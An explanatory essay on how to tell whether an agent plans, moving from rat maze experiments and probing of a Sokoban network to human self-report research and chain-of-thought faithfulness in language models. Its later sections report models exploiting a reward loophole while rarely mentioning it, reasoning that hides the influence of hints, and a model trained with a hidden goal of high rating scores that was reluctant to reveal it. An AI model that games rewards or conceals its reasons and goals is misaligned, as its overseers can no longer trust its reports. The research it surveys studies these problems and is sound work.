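# How to judge whether an agent plans when it leaves no written record of its plan

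## What planning means and why behaviour alone may not show it

In everyday speech, planning means working out what to do before doing it. Psychologists, neuroscientists, philosophers and computer scientists study it in people, other animals and machines, and have long disagreed about which of these agents plan. Planning can be hard to identify from behaviour alone. For example, two rats might run through a maze to a piece of food, taking the same turns at the same speed. One predicted where each turn would lead and chose the route that ended in food, while the other turned left at the junction because turning left had led to food before. Films of the two runs would look the same, and neither rat could write down or explain how it chose its route.

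Like the rats, many of the agents that interest researchers leave no written record of any plan. Examples include a jay that hides a nut and a neural network (a program made of many simple units, joined by connections that training adjusts) that solves puzzles without printing an explanation. Whether such an agent plans depends partly on what happens inside it and partly on what "plans" means, since the word has at least four meanings in current use.

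### Four senses of the word

Psychologists often use "plan" to mean a hierarchy of instructions. Behaviourism dominated psychology when Miller, Galanter and Pribram wrote *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960). Behaviourists explained what animals do by observable stimuli, responses and rewards, and ignored whatever happened in between. Edward Tolman had already argued, from experiments with rats, that an animal builds something like a map of its surroundings. His critic Edwin Guthrie answered that a map does not make anybody move. The book's opening chapter, *Images and Plans*, reprints Guthrie's complaint that Tolman's theory leaves the rat "buried in thought" and cannot explain how it gets to the food, if it does.

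Miller and colleagues thought the complaint was fair, and they proposed the plan as the missing step between knowing and doing. By a plan they meant any hierarchical process that controls the order in which an organism performs a series of operations. Their basic unit was a loop called TOTE, for "test, operate, test, exit". Someone hammering a nail checks whether it sticks out, hits it if it does, checks again, and stops when it is flush. Small loops sit inside larger ones, as hammering a nail is part of building a shelf. The idea owed a good deal to cybernetics, the study of control by feedback. *Information Processing*, a later account of cognitive psychology's vocabulary, quotes them as saying that their main concern was to find out whether cybernetics had any relevance for psychology.

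Plans of this kind can be very sketchy. The opening chapter describes someone who decides, while brushing his teeth, to answer his letters after lunch, and who works out the stamps and envelopes when he gets to them. People disagree about how much order a plan has to fix. *We do as we construe* compares the plans of the older theories to recipes, which fix the steps and their order. But *Chunking of Control* points out that a cook making scrambled eggs may find the saucepan before or after the eggs. It is still one task, so a fixed list of steps can't be what makes it one. According to *The Forms and Structures of Chimpanzee Algae Fishing*, several earlier researchers took similar flexibility in wild animals as a sign of planning ahead, when an animal varies the order of its steps to suit the situation and later steps depend on earlier choices. A routine that is merely hierarchical would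 be weaker evidence, since an animal could be born with one.

In reinforcement learning (the branch of computer science in which agents learn from reward) and in much of neuroscience, planning means choosing actions by their predicted consequences. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) collect several versions of this definition in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Older, symbolic AI treated planning as a search for a sequence of actions leading from the present state to a goal. The neuroscientists Mattar and Lengyel, whom they cite, define it as selecting actions by how desirable their outcomes are. Reinforcement learning researchers usually add that the agent uses a world model, a component that predicts what the environment will do next.

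In the philosophy of action, Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) treats a plan as a commitment that settles later action. Someone who decides on Monday to take the early train on Friday stops weighing the alternatives, turns down a Thursday night party, and starts working out how to get to the station. The plan is valuable because it stays fixed. An agent that recalculated its best option every second would be planning in the reinforcement learning sense, but it would have no plans in Bratman's sense because it would never commit to a later action.

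Episodic foresight is imagining a particular future event, such as tomorrow's breakfast. In the 1980s, Endel Tulving connected it with memory by describing a patient with amnesia who could not recall any episode from his own past or say what he would be doing the next day. Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis later called the ability to remember past events and imagine future ones "mental time travel" and asked whether any other animal has it. Imagining and choosing can occur separately. A chess program compares outcomes without picturing them, while a person can daydream without making a choice. The two can also work together. *An Adaptive Motivation Approach to Understanding the ‘How’ and ‘Why’ of Wellbeing* proposes that people simulate possible futures and that these simulations determine what each option is worth to them.

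A psychologist may say that rats do not plan, meaning that they do not imagine next week, while a neuroscientist says that they do, meaning that they compare the ends of two corridors. These claims are compatible, and some disputes about animal planning likewise arise because people use the word differently. Others are real disagreements, so it helps to choose one meaning and look for evidence of planning in that sense.

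### Three conditions

Bush and colleagues needed a definition of planning that they could test on a network with no explicit world model, so they required the agent to predict, by any means, without requiring it to have a model. They say an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They define a plan as a sequence of potential future actions. For animals, it makes sense to count a representation of an action's outcome as well, because a rat at a junction might be thinking of the cheese rather than the turn.

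These conditions can be applied to very different agents, mostly because they leave open how the agent makes its predictions. They exclude a rat that runs through a familiar route in its head without comparing it with anything, because the rat has formed a plan but not evaluated it. They also exclude a general who compares campaigns but then follows orders, because his evaluation has no influence on what he does. The conditions concern only what happens at the time of choice. Bush and colleagues leave out what reinforcement learning calls background planning, in which an agent consults a world model during training and so improves the habits it will later act on. The limit on how crude a prediction can be and still count is vague, and some small animals are borderline cases.

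### Cheese or water

Suppose a maze has one junction, with cheese to the left and water to the right. A hungry and slightly thirsty rat values the cheese at 10 and the water at 6, and has gone left many times. The experimenter then feeds the rat cheese in its home cage until it hardly wants any more, so that cheese is worth 1, and puts the rat back in the maze. Which way does it turn?

That depends on how the agent chooses. A model-based agent predicts what each action will lead to and how good that would be. It keeps track of what each turn leads to (left to cheese, right to water) separately from what cheese and water are currently worth. The meal changed only the value of cheese. At the junction, the agent compares the value of cheese, 1, with that of water, 6, and turns right on the first run, although it has never found the cheese in this maze disappointing.

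A model-free agent stores one score per action, built up from past reward, in this case 10 for left and 6 for right. The score contains no information about cheese, so eating cheese in the home cage doesn't change it. The agent still turns left and reaches food it doesn't want. *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) makes the same distinction. A model-free learner values actions by their history of reward, and it cannot plan because it has no causal model of the world. Model-free learning resembles what animal behaviour researchers call associative learning, in which rewards and repeated pairings strengthen responses to stimuli without any prediction of what an action will lead to.

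This is the logic of devaluing a reward. The experimenter changes what an outcome is worth, somewhere away from the place where the animal works for it, and watches the next choice. It does have to be the next choice, or near it, because a model-free agent catches up. Suppose that after every run it moves its score a tenth of the way towards the reward it has just received:

new score = old score + 0.1 × (reward − old score)

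The score for left then falls from 10 to 9.1 after one run on the unwanted cheese, to 8.3 after two, and to 5.8 after six. That is below 6, so on the seventh run the agent turns right. An experimenter who looked only at the tenth run would see no difference between the two agents. (A common precaution is to leave both arms empty during the test, so that the animal learns nothing new about how the cheese tastes.)

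Animals seldom rely only on planning or only on habit. The brain appears to have both a model-based system and a model-free one, according to *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), and routine practice may shift control of a skill from the first to the second. The two systems also compete, particularly when a plan and a habit favour different actions, as *A Novel Model for Arbitration between Planning and Habitual Control Systems* (2017) notes. A rat that turns left after its meal may therefore be able to plan, but be acting from habit because it has run the maze so often.

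Another agent only consults a table, in which one row reads "hungry: go left" and another reads "sated: go right". After the meal it turns right on the first run, as the model-based agent does, but without predicting anything. Some people would say that it has a plan, because in *A plan* (LaValle, 2020) a plan may specify actions as a function of the agent's state, which is what the table does. But by the three conditions the table agent doesn't plan, since it never evaluates anything.

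A better experiment exposes it. After the cheese meal, the experimenter swaps the cheese and the water, then carries the animal to each end of the maze so that it learns where each one is. Left now leads to water, worth 6, and right leads to cheese, worth 1.

| Agent | Hungry | After the cheese meal | After the meal and the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based | left | right | left |
| Model-free | left | left | left |
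| Table | left | right | right |

Only the model-based agent is right every time. The model-free agent also gets the last test right, but only because its old habit happens to lead it to the water. Neither test is enough on its own.

An animal can pass both tests without planning if it follows a heuristic, a rule that picks an action from features of the present situation alone. One such rule is to head for the strongest smell of food, unless it is the smell of the last meal. An animal with that rule passes both tests if the smell of cheese reaches the junction, so the experimenter should seal the cheese in.

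A cleverer agent is harder to classify. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* describes how a model-based system can simulate experience and use it to train a model-free one, so that plans turn into stored values. If such an agent has an hour between its meal and the test, it might simulate running the maze, lower its score for left to 1, and then turn right at the junction. Its first turn after the meal is the same as the planner's, but it predicted the consequences earlier and used only a stored score when it chose.

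### The lookup table

Adding a row for the swap repairs the table agent, and another row can handle each new test. For any set of situations in which someone has tested a planner, a table can list what the planner did in each one, and an agent that follows that table will match the planner on every test.

The best-known version of this idea appears in the philosopher Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, which is about intelligence, not planning. Block attacked the view that being intelligent, at least in conversation, means being able to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. That view derives from Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

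Block imagines every string of sentences that a person could type in an hour, an enormous but finite number. A large team of programmers goes through them and keeps those that read as a conversation in which one party always makes sense. To make that party convincing, they might give the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. They load these strings into a machine. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence in that string. When the judge answers, the machine looks for strings that begin with all three sentences, and it repeats this process for the hour. The machine can reply sensibly to anything the judge types, but Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the cleverness is the programmers'. He compares it to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by passing each one's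 moves to the other, and so plays brilliant chess without working out any of the moves himself.

He concludes that whether behaviour counts as intelligent depends partly on the processing that produced it. His argument rules out at least one kind of processing, but it doesn't require processing like ours. If Martians talked and traded with us for years and then turned out to have quite different machinery in their heads, he thinks it would be chauvinism to call them stupid. This matters for planning because nobody expects a crow or a neural network to work things out the way a person does.

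The obvious objection to Block's machine is that it could not exist. By his own estimate, there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of twenty words. If 10^15 of them make sense and an hour's conversation takes a hundred, there are 10^1500 possible strings, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block answers that his opponents were making a claim about the concept of intelligence, which a merely possible counterexample can refute. He also answers the complaint that his machine can only handle a test of limited length, saying that people have the same limit because they die.

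*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, disputes the argument. It holds that if the machine lacks intelligence, the reason lies in its linguistic behaviour and not in its inner processes. If that is right, someone who examined the behaviour properly could tell from it alone whether the machine was intelligent. Even so, no finite set of observed behaviour entails that an agent planned, because some table would have produced the same behaviour.

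Behaviour can still be evidence of planning. Block could ignore the size of the table because he was arguing about a concept, but it matters to someone testing a real rat. Suppose a maze has ten arms with a different food in each, and each food can be worth a lot, a little or nothing. A planner needs twenty facts: what lies in each arm and what each food is worth now. A table needs a row for every combination of values, which makes 3^10 or 59,049 rows, and if the foods can also change places it needs more than 200 billion. Evolution, training or a programmer has to fill in those rows, and where a row is missing the agent has no basis for choosing. If an animal chooses well in combinations drawn at random from so many, and has met none of them before, it is very unlikely to be using a table.

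It may well be using a heuristic, though. Short rules can handle new cases with little computation, as the smell rule did, and in practice they are the serious alternative to planning. Bush and colleagues faced this problem with their network, which plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get one stuck for good. Networks of its type play very well, and they solve more puzzles when they have to stand still for a few steps before moving, as if they were using the time to plan. Bush and colleagues still regarded the question as open, because complicated learned heuristics might have produced the same behaviour.

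An old story about a dog also shows how the same behaviour can have different explanations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition*, the Stoic Chrysippus imagined a dog tracking a rabbit to a place where the path splits in three. The dog sniffs at two of the paths, finds no scent, and runs down the third without sniffing. Perhaps it ruled out the first two paths and concluded that the rabbit took the third. Or perhaps, as the philosopher Michael Rescorla has suggested, it adjusted probabilities as it sniffed, which would lead it to run down the same path.

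Animal researchers have traditionally broken such ties with Morgan's Canon, a rule the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan laid down in 1894 against explaining an action by a higher mental faculty when a lower one would do. Critics point out that it is unclear how to rank faculties and that psychologists seldom apply the rule to people. Elliott Sober argues that comparative psychology already leans towards denying that animals have mental capacities, because researchers start by assuming that an animal lacks the capacity and treat a false positive as a worse mistake than a false negative. The ten-armed maze shows another weakness. Looking up a row is surely a lower faculty than predicting, so the rule favours the lookup explanation, even though that means attributing 200 billion rows to a rat.

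### Reading the inside and changing it

If two agents can behave alike and differ within, the natural move is to look within. Researchers do this in two ways.

Decoding is reading information out of neural activity, or out of a network's internal activations, with a fitted predictor. In networks the predictor goes by the name of a probe. Bush and colleagues used linear probes, which are about as simple as probes get. The network's activations at some place form a list of numbers *g*; for each possible answer *k* (that the agent will push a box left off this square, for instance, or never push one off it) the probe has a list of weights *w*ₖ, and it computes a score by multiplying the two lists term by term and adding up:

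score for *k* = *w*ₖ · *g*

The highest score is the probe's answer. The researchers fit the weights on some games and check the answers on others.

A probe can succeed even when the agent has no plan. If the layout of the maze reveals where the agent will go, the probe could learn to predict the route from the layout alone. Bush and colleagues therefore also trained probes that received only the raw puzzle board and compared the results. A probe may also detect something that merely correlates with the choice. In the cheese maze, a decoder trained on sated and hungry rats could predict right turns accurately by detecting a full stomach, and the swap test would be needed to reveal this. Chemical signals in the brain are also ambiguous. Dopamine responses to unexpected rewards fit model-free learning well, as *Navigation through the complex world* explains, but dopamine also appears in tasks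 that seem to require model-based reasoning, and its role there is unknown.

Even if the decoder is sound and the rat's brain does contain the information "water on the right", the rat may not be using it. Similarly, a speedometer needle shows how fast a car is going, but bending the needle won't slow the car down.

An intervention settles that by changing an internal state to see whether behaviour changes as it should if that state were the plan. In a network this is simple to do. Bush and colleagues took the weights their probe had learned for some answer *k* and added them to the activations:

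new *g* = *g* + *w*ₖ

If the network uses those activations to plan, it should now behave as though *k* were its plan. The researchers built puzzles with a short route and a long one, and tried to steer the agent onto the long one, which it would not otherwise take. Such a test is worth running because its prediction is precise. Disturbing almost any system will change its behaviour, so the researchers also added random weights of similar size to see whether any disturbance would have had the same effect.

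An intervention that changes an agent's behaviour does not prove that the agent plans, because the altered state might only be a stored command to turn right. Changing that command would change the turn even if the agent had never compared right with left. Evidence that the agent evaluates its options has to come from elsewhere, for example from watching it adopt a route, find a problem with it before moving, and switch to another. Failure to find a plan is even less conclusive, since a researcher has to guess what form the plan takes before looking for it. Linear probes assume that the network stores the information linearly, and Bush and colleagues acknowledge that other networks may require different probes.

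### Why a written plan would not settle it

Planning does not require writing. None of the three conditions mentions it, and the person who decided at the washbasin to answer his letters after lunch had a plan without writing it down.

A written plan doesn't prove that an agent plans, either. Suppose the table agent had a printer, and its row for "sated" also contained the sentence "Cheese is worth only 1 to me now and water is worth 6, so I will go right." The agent would print the sentence and turn right. It would have made no evaluation, although the sentence looks like a record of one, and it would still turn right if the sentence were deleted from the table. What people and language models say about their own reasons can also mislead, in less contrived ways.

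In *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman doubts that even an honest plan has the same structure as the action it accompanies. She compares a plan to a map, which leaves out most of the terrain because the traveller will be able to see it. Nobody can reconstruct from the map alone how a particular traveller used it. She also recounts an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel that shows how readily people supply a missing plan themselves. Students asked yes-or-no questions about their personal problems to someone they believed was a counsellor in the next room, who answered at random. The students found the answers to be sensible advice, and when two answers conflicted, they decided that the counsellor had learned more in the meantime or had some deeper purpose.

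## Asking the agent: what people and language models say about their own plans

People and language models (neural networks trained on huge amounts of text to write more of it) can both say what they were doing. A researcher who wants to know whether someone worked out a route in advance or turned left out of habit could save a lot of trouble by asking. The answer is a self-report, and it is useful if it depends on what went on inside the agent. If the agent would have given the same answer whether or not it planned, it isn't evidence either way.

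A self-report can be wrong because the agent has no access to the process it is describing, because it makes up a story afterwards, or because it lies. People who lack access don't always make up a story. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) borrow an example from the psychologist George Miller. People asked for their mother's maiden name recall it at once, but when asked how they came up with it, they can only say that it just came to them. Paying people to tell the truth might work on liars, who do have access, but it wouldn't help with people who make up a story, or confabulate, because they believe what they are saying.

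### Stockings, detergents and cords

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. In their view, people explain themselves by using a theory about what usually causes what to pick a plausible cause, and they are right only when that theory happens to fit the case.

In one of their studies, they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The four pairs were identical. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the researchers asked directly whether position could have made a difference, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer. (The researchers had not expected the effect either. They had been trying to influence people with the smell of the garments,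 which didn't work.)

In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions such as naming a detergent. Some pairs were meant to prompt a particular answer, as "ocean" and "moon" were for the brand Tide. Eight such pairs doubled the average frequency of the intended answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

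An older experiment by Norman Maier, which Nisbett and Wilson retell, is closer to planning. People had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. After someone had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, the person tied a weight to a cord, swung it like a pendulum, and caught it while holding the other. Maier then asked people how they had thought of the idea. Most said something like "it just dawned on me", while a psychology professor described thinking of swinging across a river and picturing monkeys in trees. When Maier kept questioning them, slightly less than a third mentioned his hint. Maier had first shown some people a useless hint, twirling a weight on a cord, and all of them said the useless hint had helped and denied that the real one had.

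These people could say what they were about to do, but they didn't know where the plan had come from. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply to the stocking study, makes a similar distinction. It argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and introspection with reasoning and memory. A shopper might truthfully say that she looked at each pair and then settled on the last, without knowing why it seemed better. To find out whether she planned, a researcher needs to know about the looking and comparing, but Nisbett and Wilson's evidence is mostly about the causes.

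Their evidence has other limits. They admit choosing situations where they expected people to be wrong, although they were no better than their subjects at guessing what would have an effect. The position effect also appears only in the group's choices as a whole. About a quarter of the shoppers would have chosen the right-hand pair even if position had made no difference, so the researchers could not tell which individuals had given a false explanation.

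Nisbett and Wilson proposed comparing people's explanations of their choices with those of outsiders who had only read a description of the situation. If the people who made the choices were no more accurate, they probably had no private source of information. This test was hard to apply, partly because an insider and an outsider can give the same answer for different reasons. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, describe how the research stalled with the tests still inconclusive. They wanted an experiment that could show when a particular person's explanation was wrong.

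### Defending the wrong face

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed each of 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. On three of the fifteen trials, he used a card trick to secretly hand over the other photograph instead.

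People noticed the switch at the time in 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Including all later signs of detection, even those from the final interviews, raised the total to no more than 26%. People did not notice the switch more often when the two faces were less alike. The researchers call this effect choice blindness, and it also occurs when people taste jam or smell tea.

On most of the other trials, people explained a choice they had not made. Some explanations were plainly invented. For example, one person who had picked a photograph of a blonde woman said she had chosen it for the woman's dark hair. Others must have come from the original choice, as when someone holding a photograph of a solemn woman said he liked her smile. Raters who did not know which trials were which found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between explanations of real choices and explanations of switched ones.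 In the 2006 study, 80 people made similar choices and detected 27.5% of the switches. The researchers compared 228 explanations of real choices with 163 of switched ones, using word counts and a statistical analysis of meaning, and found very few differences.

Petter Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews after the experiment ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed but were too polite to say so. The 2005 paper raises, without endorsing, a more radical reading that people also make up their explanations of choices they really made. The similarity between the two sets of explanations doesn't establish this, because a sincere account and an invented one can sound alike. The experiment does show that fluency and confidence don't indicate whether an explanation is true.

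Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, suspected that the problem was how the experimenters asked. They repeated the card trick with 30 students. They handed back one of the three switched photographs face down and interviewed the student for 17 to 45 minutes before letting them turn it over. The interviewer asked the student to return in memory to the moment of choosing, hear the question and see the two photographs again, and describe what happened first and what happened next. The interviewer never asked why, and whenever the student began to justify the choice or generalise, steered the conversation back to that moment. Students then described, for instance, keeping one face in mind and laying it over the other like a tracing.

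Students detected the switch in 80% of cases after the interview, against 33% without it. They often noticed it late, but the gap was also large for switches they noticed as soon as they saw the photograph (8 of 25 cases with the interview, 5 of 48 without it). Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people are usually unaware of how they decide but can become aware of it with help.

That may be right, but the result is weaker evidence for it than the percentages suggest. During the interview, a student spent at least a quarter of an hour recalling a face before seeing the wrong one. This is good practice at remembering the face, which is all a student needs to do to notice the switch. The interviewer had also switched the photographs, and so knew which ones were wrong. Petitmengin and colleagues reply that the interviewer supplied no details of the faces, and they kept recordings so that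 others could check. Still, the study shows that a bad answer to "why did you choose this?" may be partly due to the question.

### Patients with a divided brain

Choice blindness experiments rely on a false photograph, but in split-brain patients, experimenters can hide the cause of an action from the part of the brain that explains it. Surgeons had cut the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of these patients' brains to control severe epilepsy. The right half receives what the patient sees on the left and largely controls the left hand, while in most people the left half controls speech.

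In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a split-brain patient two pictures at once, a chicken's claw on the right and a snow scene on the left. When they asked him to choose a matching picture with each hand, his right hand pointed to a chicken and his left to a shovel. Asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you needed a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The half of his brain that controlled speech had seen the shovel but not the snow, so he came up with a reason that fitted. In a similar test, Gazzaniga flashed the word "walk" to the right half of a patient's brain. The patient stood up and began to leave, and when Gazzaniga asked where he was going, he said he was going to get a Coke. That was not what had made him stand up, though a listener would have taken it for an ordinary plan.

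Here the experimenter knows the real cause and knows that the patient had no access to it, so the patient's explanation was made up. Such patients show that people can confabulate sincerely and without hesitation, but not how often people with intact brains do it. Johansson and colleagues point out that people with neurological conditions often say things that anyone can see are false, while the supposed confabulations of healthy people are plausible. Healthy people also have an intact connection between the two halves of the brain.

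### When a report is worth having

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon (1980) argue that critics had rejected good verbal reports along with bad ones. They start from a simple model of memory in which a short-term store holds whatever a person is attending to. People who talk while they work can report what is in the store with little extra effort. People who are asked later have to rely on what they still remember, and they can only infer information they never attended to. Ericsson and Simon argue that Nisbett and Wilson's subjects gave bad answers because they were asked about things they had never attended to, such as which end of the row a pair of stockings lay on.

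How a researcher asks therefore matters a good deal. A person who thinks aloud while solving a problem usually reports what they are attending to, either directly or after putting an image into words. A person who must report only certain things, such as every hazard seen while driving, has to sort through what they notice, and this may change how they drive. Asking for reasons demands still more, since people often act without attending to any reason. The least reliable answers may come from asking "How did you do these tasks?" at the end of a long session. By then, the person has forgotten the individual trials and may have become so practised that they paid little attention to what they were doing.

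They also give an example about planning. Suppose people have solved a problem and a researcher asks whether they used subgoals. A yes is weak evidence, because someone could easily say yes without remembering any. But if a person immediately names a particular subgoal that is relevant to the problem and agrees with other evidence of how they solved it, their answer is much harder to explain unless the subgoal was in memory.

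The same reasoning favours a plan that someone states before acting. A person in the cheese maze who says at the entrance "I'll go right, because I'm full of cheese and the water is on the right" has made a prediction that can fail. If the experimenter then says the cheese and water have been swapped, and the person says "left, then" and goes left, the stated plan and the turn have changed together. Silence is less informative, because a person may have planned without attending to it, or so quickly that there was nothing to say.

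### Slips of the tongue

Speech can also reveal a plan that the speaker never mentions. Someone who means to say "a reading list" may say "a leading list". The "l" belongs to "list", which the speaker has not yet said, so some representation of "list" must already have been active when the speaker started to say "reading". Linguists call this an anticipation. The opposite slip, in which the speaker repeats an earlier sound by mistake, is weaker evidence of planning because the sound might be left over from the earlier word.

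One slip proves very little, because a wrong "l" could come from anywhere. The evidence comes from large collections, such as the one the linguist Victoria Fromkin published in the 1970s, in which the intruding sound comes from nearby words much more often than it would by chance. Slips also suggest that speakers choose words further in advance than they prepare sounds. When two sounds change places, they usually come from neighbouring words, but whole words can change places across a longer stretch, as in "I'd hear one if I knew it" for "I'd know one if I heard it". In the 1990s, Gary Dell and colleagues found that when people practised tongue-twisters, they made fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors were anticipations.

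Speakers make these slips unintentionally and often fail to notice them, so the slips involve neither deceit nor invented explanation. They show that the speaker has prepared an utterance, which is a plan in the sense used here, but not that the speaker compared it with alternatives. Blends, such as "grastly" from "grizzly" and "ghastly", are slightly better evidence of comparison because both words must have been active at once. But the two words could have competed without the speaker predicting how listeners would react to either.

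### Testing the chain of thought with hints

Many language models write out reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. It seems ideal by Ericsson and Simon's standards for a report, since the model produces it during the task. To test whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what led to the answer, researchers often plant a hint. They give a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B. Then they repeat the question with a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model now answers C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it. They do this with many questions, because a model's answers vary somewhat from run to run even without a hint.

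Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. They tried suggesting answers to the models, and also showing them worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. Across thirteen kinds of task, these hints lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the hints.

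Those models lacked the long training in reasoning that later ones received. Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two models that had received it in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. The researchers also trained models on tasks with a loophole that earned reward for wrong answers. The models learned to use the loophole on more than 99% of questions, but in most of the tasks they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

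METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, replied in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that easy hints make a poor test because a model can follow them without any reasoning. When METR used clues complicated enough that the model had to work through them in writing, the text nearly always showed that the model had used them. Ericsson and Simon would have expected something similar in people, who are more likely to report what they had to hold in mind. A chain of thought is therefore better evidence about a long calculation than about the influence of an easy hint.

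An unfaithful chain of thought may be a sign of planning. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) argue that a model which rationalises a suggested answer must have been considering that answer before it began to write, and that the steps it wrote led up to it. This would be latent planning, which happens in the model's activations and does not appear in its text. But "must" is too strong, because the suggestion stays in the prompt throughout and might pull the reasoning towards the suggested answer one word at a time, without the model having settled on it at the start.

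### How a model adds 36 and 59

Hint tests compare a model's text with its answers, but researchers can also compare the text with the computation itself. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path in the computation estimates the sum while a parallel path computes the last digit, 5, and together they give 95. But when someone asks the model how it got the answer, it describes the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying the 1.

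Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, and learned to do arithmetic separately. If so, the model's explanation is much like those of Nisbett and Wilson's subjects, since an outsider would also have guessed the schoolbook method. The model has no access to the process here, so it would presumably give the same explanation if the traced computation were quite different.

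A model's written reasoning matches its computation in some cases but not in others. When the model worked out the square root of 0.64, it wrote that it was taking the square root of 64 as an intermediate step, and the researchers found that step in its activations. When they asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation they could find no trace of. When they also gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to that answer.

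Anthropic also studied a version of Claude that it had trained to pursue a hidden goal, which was to get high scores from the programs that rated its answers. This version was reluctant to reveal the goal when asked, although the researchers could find signs of it in the activations. This looks more like deceit, because information about the goal was present in the model and influenced what it did. Calling it a lie would also require evidence that the model could have reported the goal but withheld it.

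The traced computation is not a perfect record either. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the technical account of this work, describes how the researchers built a more readable replacement that imitates parts of Claude and traced the steps in that instead of in Claude itself. They then altered the corresponding activations in Claude to see whether its output changed as predicted. The method gave them a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successes, including one about choosing a rhyme before writing the line. A calculation that doesn't appear in a trace may still have happened somewhere the method doesn't reach.

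### Planting a thought and asking about it

In all these cases, researchers had to discover what was going on inside the model before they could check its report. It is easier to put something there, which Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, calls concept injection. To obtain a pattern for shouting, for example, he recorded a model's activations while it read text in capital letters and subtracted its activations for ordinary text. He then scaled the pattern to a chosen strength and added it to the activations while the model was doing something else, much as Bush and colleagues did with their Sokoban player. But Lindsey could also question his model, so he told it that he might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about.

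Lindsey set four requirements for a report to count as introspective. The report has to be accurate, and it has to depend on the internal state, so that a different state would have led to a different report. This dependence has to run inside the model, because a model that is already rambling about bread could notice this from its own words, as anyone else could. The model also has to register something about the state before describing it. A model doesn't meet this requirement if it begins "I am thinking about" and then says "bread" because the injected pattern made that word likely. Asking for a yes or no first helps test this requirement, since a pattern for bread has no direct connection with the idea of an injection, but Lindsey regards this as only indirect evidence.

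When Lindsey injected a concept at the right layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best models he tested, detected and named it in about 20% of trials. Often, the concept had not yet appeared in their text when they said they noticed something. Opus 4.1 gave no false alarms on trials without an injection. But it also embellished its reports with details that Lindsey says he cannot verify, such as describing an injected thought as "overly intense".

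In another experiment, on intention, he made it appear that the model had answered a question with the single unrelated word "bread". Afterwards, the model said the word was an accident. But when he also injected the pattern for bread into the activations from just before that reply, the model said it had meant to say the word. Its report therefore depended partly on a record of its own earlier state, as a report of a plan should. A researcher can also use this method to make a model claim that it intended a word it never chose, much as Johansson's participants defended choosing a face they had not chosen.

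Lederman and Mahowald (2026) later repeated the main experiment in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, using 821 concepts and two large models with public weights, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They excluded garbled replies and found that Qwen detected an injection in 4% to 54% of trials, depending on the layer, and Llama in 4% to 32%. Neither model gave a false alarm in the few dozen trials without an injection. Naming the concept was much harder, and neither model did so in more than 14% of trials at any layer.

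An injection might simply make a model agree with things, so they also asked questions to which the answer was clearly no. Models rarely answered yes to the simple ones. But at many layers, a model with an injection was as likely to say that another model had received one as to say that it had itself. Even at a layer and strength where this did not happen, Qwen answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered yes more often when asked about its own injection, so it can detect injections to some extent, but less than the raw figures suggest.

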